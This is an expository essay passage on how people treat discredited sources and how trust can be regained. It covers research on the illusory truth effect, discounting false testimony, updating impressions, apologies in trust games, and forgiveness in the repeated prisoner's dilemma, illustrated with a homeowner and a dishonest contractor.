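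## How people treat a discredited source, and how trust can be regained

Rules for dealing with deceivers work only if people can follow them. A juror may decide to disregard a lying witness and still be swayed by what he said. The homeowner may decide to ignore the contractor's warning, then notice a month later that she thinks her wiring is dangerous but can't remember why.

### Repeated claims from unreliable sources

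People tend to rate a statement as more credible if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Reading is believing* (2011) describes five experiments on whether an unreliable source prevents this. Undergraduates read statements from one reliable source and one unreliable one. They rated statements they had read several times as more valid than those they had read once or never, regardless of the source. It made no difference whether they learned about the unreliable source before or after reading. The suggested explanation is that familiarity makes a statement feel true when people can't recall where it came from.

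So the homeowner may believe the contractor more each time he repeats his warning, although the repetition gives her little new evidence. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) extends this effect from the statement to the person who makes it, so she may also find him more credible.

John Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran tested whether it matters if a source is a liar or a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense, someone who doesn't care about the truth. *New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes their three experiments. In the first, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them true, attributed to an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. The students believed the average person most and the liar least. That ranking was reasonable if they expected the liar to say false things more often than the bullshitter.

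The second experiment added repetition. The researchers showed 293 students 66 statements, some once and some twice, and later asked them to judge the truth of 88 statements, including new ones. They told one group that the author had orders to include obvious lies, and another that the author had orders to write with no regard for truth. Students who heard this before reading were less affected by repetition, whichever group they were in. Students who heard it afterwards corrected for the lies but not for the bullshit, and kept rating the repeated false statements as true. In the third experiment, the researchers told 318 students that exactly half of the statements were false, whatever the source, and found the same pattern. So the students weren't simply assuming that a bullshitter is right more often than a liar.

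Petrocelli points out that the statements were neutral trivia, and that the students read a description of the source but never saw it behave badly. An earlier experiment by his group suggests that the difference can last. People read an advertisement for a gluten-free pizza and then learned that the advertiser was a liar or a bullshitter. Two weeks later, those who had heard "bullshitter" liked the pizza more. Petrocelli, Seta and Seta (2022) reported in a conference abstract on the same question, *Bullshit Can be More Persuasive Than Lies*, that calling the source a bullshitter rather than a liar left people closer to the advertised view, both immediately and after a delay.

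Early warnings reduced the effect of repetition for Petrocelli's students but not for the students in *Reading is believing*. This may be because the students in the earlier study had to remember which of two sources had made each statement, while Petrocelli's students had only one author to remember. The homeowner is more like the students in the earlier study, because she has heard about her wiring from the contractor, an electrician and several neighbours. She can protect herself by writing down who told her what.

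### Ignoring a message exposed as false

Schul's *Coping with invalid messages by increasing or decreasing processing complexity* reviews experiments on how well people can disregard a single statement after learning that it was false. The results vary a good deal with the circumstances.

How well people disregard a statement depends on the reason for discarding it. Mock jurors discount testimony fairly well when they learn that the witness couldn't have seen the events. They do worse when the judge excludes evidence on procedural grounds, for example because someone recorded a conversation illegally. Illegally recorded words may still be true, so jurors have less reason to want to ignore them.

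Expecting lies also helps people disregard them. In a 1975 experiment, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard gave students false scores on a test and then told them the scores were invented. The students' opinions of their own ability still leaned toward the scores. Schul suggests that the students had no reason to doubt the experimenter when they first heard the scores, whereas jurors know from the start that some witnesses lie. If truth-default theory is right, most people, like the students, don't expect lies when a deceiver first speaks to them.

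Even jurors only partly succeed in disregarding discredited testimony. In one mock trial, people kept it out of their verdicts but let it affect how aggressive and likeable they found the defendant. They protected only the judgement the court had asked them to make. Similarly, when the homeowner decides about the wiring, she may disregard the contractor's claim that the first electrician is careless, yet still be reluctant to recommend that electrician to a friend.

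Schul and Goren found that people discount strong testimony more completely than weak testimony. They suggest that a hearer notices how much a confident witness has moved her and corrects for it, but doesn't notice the effect of a mild remark. So the homeowner should perhaps worry more about things the contractor mentioned in passing than about his talk of house fires.

People can also correct too much. Schul imagines a selection committee that has two letters about a job applicant, one calling him lazy and the other overly competitive, and then learns that the second letter is unreliable. In an experiment of this kind by Schul and Mayo, people who got the two criticisms from different sources properly discarded the discredited one. People who got both from a single source also gave too little weight to the valid one, and ended up thinking too well of the applicant. Some doubt about a proven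 liar's other statements is justified. But if the contractor who lied about the cable also said that the fuse box is old, and the homeowner has seen that it is, she shouldn't let the lie make her doubt it.

Hearers seem best protected when they consider each statement both as if it were true and as if it were false. Suspicious readers in several experiments took longer to read, and Schul thinks they were better at discarding false information because they already had a second interpretation. He doubts that this works when most messages may be false, because it takes too much effort. A hearer who constantly faces doubtful claims may do better to ignore the source.

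Being deceived also changes how people treat the next speaker. Mazursky and Schul gave people facts about several cars and then told them that one of the facts was false. When car owners later judged other cars, they relied more on who was speaking and less on the details, while people without cars did the reverse. Each group seems to have given up the method that had just failed. The homeowner knows nothing about wiring, so if she stops relying on tradesmen's reputations and tries to judge the technical details herself, she may be easier to fool than before.

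### How bad impressions change

Many older experiments found that people revise their opinion of someone more after bad behaviour than after good. The usual explanation is that a bad act is better evidence of character, because bad people often behave well but good people rarely behave badly. For the same reason, one overcharge outweighed several of the contractor's correct bills.

Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) removed that difference in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Participants predicted whether each of two people would give a stranger painful electric shocks for money. One would do it for about £0.43 a shock, while the other wanted £2.40. The researchers generated both sets of choices with a formula, so that a perfect reasoner would learn about the two people equally quickly. Participants rated each person from "nasty" to "nice" as they went along, and in most of the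 experiments also rated how sure they were.

Participants judged both the better and the worse person accurately, and in one experiment entrusted the better person with twice as much money. But they were less sure about the worse person and changed their minds about him more readily. In a final experiment with 364 participants, the person's behaviour changed partway through. When it improved, ratings rose more for someone who had started out bad than for someone who had started out good. Part of that gap may be because a good rating has less room to rise, but this wouldn't explain why people felt less certain about the worse person.

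Later studies found the same uncertainty in other groups. *Exposure to violence affects the development of moral impressions and trust behavior* reports it among men in prison. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* reports it in a comparison group of 106 people, but the uncertainty was much weaker in 20 people with the disorder.

These results don't overturn the older ones. Participants in the final experiment still reacted more strongly to bad news, moving their ratings by about 22 points when behaviour got worse and only 11 when it got better. Todorov (2018) reconciles the two sets of results in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, writing that a single immoral act is often enough to condemn someone, but people leave themselves room to reconsider.

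Bad impressions may have looked so stubborn in older research partly because the experiments mostly described rare and extreme acts such as theft or violence, whereas Siegel and colleagues studied milder behaviour. Siegel and colleagues also suggest that a threatening person puts people on alert, which makes them less certain and quicker to learn. In support of this, they found no such difference when participants judged good and bad basketball players. But when participants judged the same people's morals and basketball skill together, they were less sure of the immoral person's skill as well.

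*A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* (Story, Smith and colleagues, 2023) offers the opposite explanation of the results, that good impressions are unusually firm and bad ones look flexible by comparison. On this account, people tend to place others in a category of "good" and then attribute their lapses to stress or bad luck. The same habit can also preserve a bad impression, because people who dislike someone tend to attribute his good acts to social pressure or an ulterior motive.

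That matters for liars, because their good behaviour often does have an ulterior motive. The people in the shock experiments weren't trying to win anyone's trust, and participants saw every choice they made. The contractor knows the homeowner is judging him and gains if she thinks he has changed, so she has more reason than the participants did to discount good behaviour. Siegel and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to serious wrongdoing, though they probably do apply to something as mild as a few padded bills.

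### Promises and apologies after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested whether lying does more lasting damage than treating someone badly without lying. In each of seven rounds, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If she passed it, it grew to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers secretly scripted the partner's choices, returning nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in every later one.

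All 262 participants were therefore treated the same way, but they received different messages. Half got a false promise before each of the first two rounds, such as "I'll really return $12 this time." Before the third round, some received a new promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both, and some neither. The table shows how each message changed the share of participants who passed the money, in percentage points, as estimated by the researchers' model.

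| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lies, no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 |
| New promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 |
| New promise after earlier lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 |

The lies made no difference in round 3, when few participants in either group trusted the partner without a new message. Once he began to behave well, people he had cheated but not lied to soon started passing money again, while many of those he had also lied to did not. A promise worked immediately on people who had heard no lies but did little for the others. By round 6, a fair record worked nearly as well as a promise for people who had heard no lies.

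At first, the lies would have earned the partner about $12 a round instead of about $8, because more people passed him the money. But the researchers estimated that in the long run he would earn only about $5 a round, compared with $8 if he had never lied, so lying made sense only for someone who didn't expect to stay.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception. That is a strong claim to base on a handful of fair rounds, from which they extrapolated their long-run figures. Their players were also strangers who never met. But the experiment made recovery easier than it usually is, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept the money. If the homeowner dismisses the contractor, she won't find out whether his next bill would have been honest.

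The apology may have failed because it expressed regret for taking so much but didn't mention the lies or offer any money back. In a later trust game, *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* found that people who received an apology passed more to the partner who had wronged them, though still less than before the offence.

Researchers have also compared apology with denial. In a 2004 study that Schweitzer and colleagues describe, participants watched a job candidate respond to being accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology worked better if she was accused of incompetence, and a denial worked better if she was accused of dishonesty. This makes some sense, since a person who admits to an error may have learned from it, while a person who admits to fraud has confirmed that she is capable of it.

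Later studies conflict on whether apology or denial restores more trust. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports that result for a company accused of corruption. But in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, people trusted a candidate who had apologised more than one who had denied the offence, even after hearing new information in the candidate's favour. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, found that an apology had mixed effects. It helped because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but something else about it counted against the speaker, presumably that it accepted the blame.

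None of this shows that a forgiven speaker deserves to be believed. A denial that succeeds despite strong evidence of guilt does so by misleading people. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) note in *Predictable and predictive emotions* that people known to have broken trust often win it back with promises and apologies that require no sacrifice.

### What should restore credit

A hearer can judge any attempt at repair by asking how much more likely an honest or reformed speaker is to make it than one who means to go on lying. Suppose the homeowner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the contractor has reformed. He would apologise 90 per cent of the time if he has, and 80 per cent of the time if he hasn't, because he would still want the next job. His apology should therefore raise her estimate only to 11 per cent.

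Now suppose he tells her that a third bill, which she never checked, was also too high, and encloses a refund of $320. A reformed man might do this three times in ten and an unreformed one three times in a hundred, so her estimate of the chance that he has reformed should rise to 53 per cent. This admission is better evidence than admitting to the two bills she had already caught, because it cost him money and told her something she didn't know. As with Vincent the waiter, she should still compare the refund with what he could gain next.

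*A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes that compensation and structural changes restore trust by making a repeat of the offence seem less likely, provided the offender offers them voluntarily. A victim is right to consider that likelihood, but it can fall without the offender becoming more honest. If the contractor has the supplier bill the homeowner directly for cable, he can no longer charge her for cable he never bought. She can rely on those bills whatever she thinks of him, but they aren't evidence of whether he would pad his hours.

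Correct bills are also weak evidence that he has changed if he expects her to check them. On the earlier figures, the probability that he is dishonest is 92 per cent after the two padded bills. If he doesn't expect checks, eight correct bills in a row would bring it below 10 per cent. If he suspects that she is checking, and a cheat would therefore pad one bill in ten instead of half of them, she would need 86 correct bills in a row.

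She learns more when he loses money by telling the truth. Suppose he says that another part of the wiring is sound, when he could have sold her a new circuit, and an independent electrician confirms it. In the earlier example, an honest contractor would say this about sound wiring 95 per cent of the time and a dishonest one 20 per cent of the time. Each confirmed answer multiplies the odds that he is honest by 4.75, so three of them would do what eight correct bills did. This holds only if he couldn't tell that she would ask someone else, and if he isn't trying to gain her trust for a larger lie.

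Someone deciding whether to trust a discredited source again should be wary of relying on a face-to-face conversation. Schul describes a study of parole officers who predicted whether prisoners would complete their parole, first from the file and again after an interview. Their first predictions distinguished those who succeeded from those who failed, but their second ones didn't. The second predictions closely followed how honest the prisoner had seemed in the interview.

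People in close relationships may want more than evidence. *How Can I Trust You Again?* surveyed people whose partners had betrayed them and found that trust had recovered by about one point on the scale since its lowest level. Recovery was most closely associated with the partner's remorse and acceptance of responsibility, and least closely with monitoring. The survey can't show that remorse caused the recovery, since people who already trusted their partners again may have remembered them as more remorseful. Constant checking may also keep the betrayal in mind, and a wife who reads her husband's messages every night may know what they say and still not trust him.

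### How much forgiveness mistakes justify

A hearer who never gives anyone a second chance will stop trusting some honest speakers because of misunderstandings. Game theorists have worked out how much forgiveness is worthwhile in a simple case, the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

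A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This works well until somebody makes a mistake. If one of two such players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. Over a long game with rare accidents, they average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

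Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that generous tit-for-tat could take over in simulated populations once ordinary tit-for-tat had driven out the worst defectors. A player using the generous version always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives a defection with some probability. That probability depends on what an opponent could gain by exploiting the forgiveness.

1. An opponent who defects once against a cooperating player gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2.
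2. If he cooperates in the next round, the generous player forgives him with probability g, and he gets his usual 3 points. Otherwise she defects and he gets nothing. On average he loses 3(1 − g).
3. The single defection doesn't pay as long as 2 < 3(1 − g), which means that g must be below one third.
4. An opponent who defects every time gets 5 points when she forgives him and 1 when she doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. That is less than the 3 points he would get by cooperating as long as g is below one half.

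The lower limit applies, so she can forgive up to about one defection in three. At that rate, an accident leads to only two further defections on average before the players cooperate again. She forgives because accidents happen, but the payoffs limit how often she can safely do so. If a lone defector got 5.5 points instead of 5, the limit would fall to one sixth, and at 6 points she couldn't safely forgive at all. Siegel and colleagues cite evidence that people also play generously when the game sometimes carries out their moves wrongly.

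This suggests that if bills are sometimes wrong by accident, the homeowner shouldn't dismiss a tradesman over the first wrong one, and that she should be less forgiving when he has more to gain. But she can't use the figure of one third to decide how often to believe a liar, because testimony differs from the game in several ways.

After every round, each player learns what the other did, but a hearer may never learn whether a statement was true. The homeowner could forgive the contractor for years without discovering that he was still cheating her. A player also has only two moves, whereas a hearer can half believe a statement, check it, or act on it only when little is at stake. The strategy depends only on the last round, so a player who has defected fifty times has the same chance of being forgiven as one who has defected once. It is generous because a defection may have been an accident.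 The homeowner may have mistaken an honest error for a lie, but if the contractor did lie, he did it on purpose.

Most important, forgiving a player is meant to influence what he does next, while believing a speaker is a judgement about what is true. It would be absurd for the homeowner to believe a random third of the contractor's statements. But she can give him another small job at a fixed price, partly to see whether he does it honestly, and still have an electrician test the cable before the contractor closes the wall.
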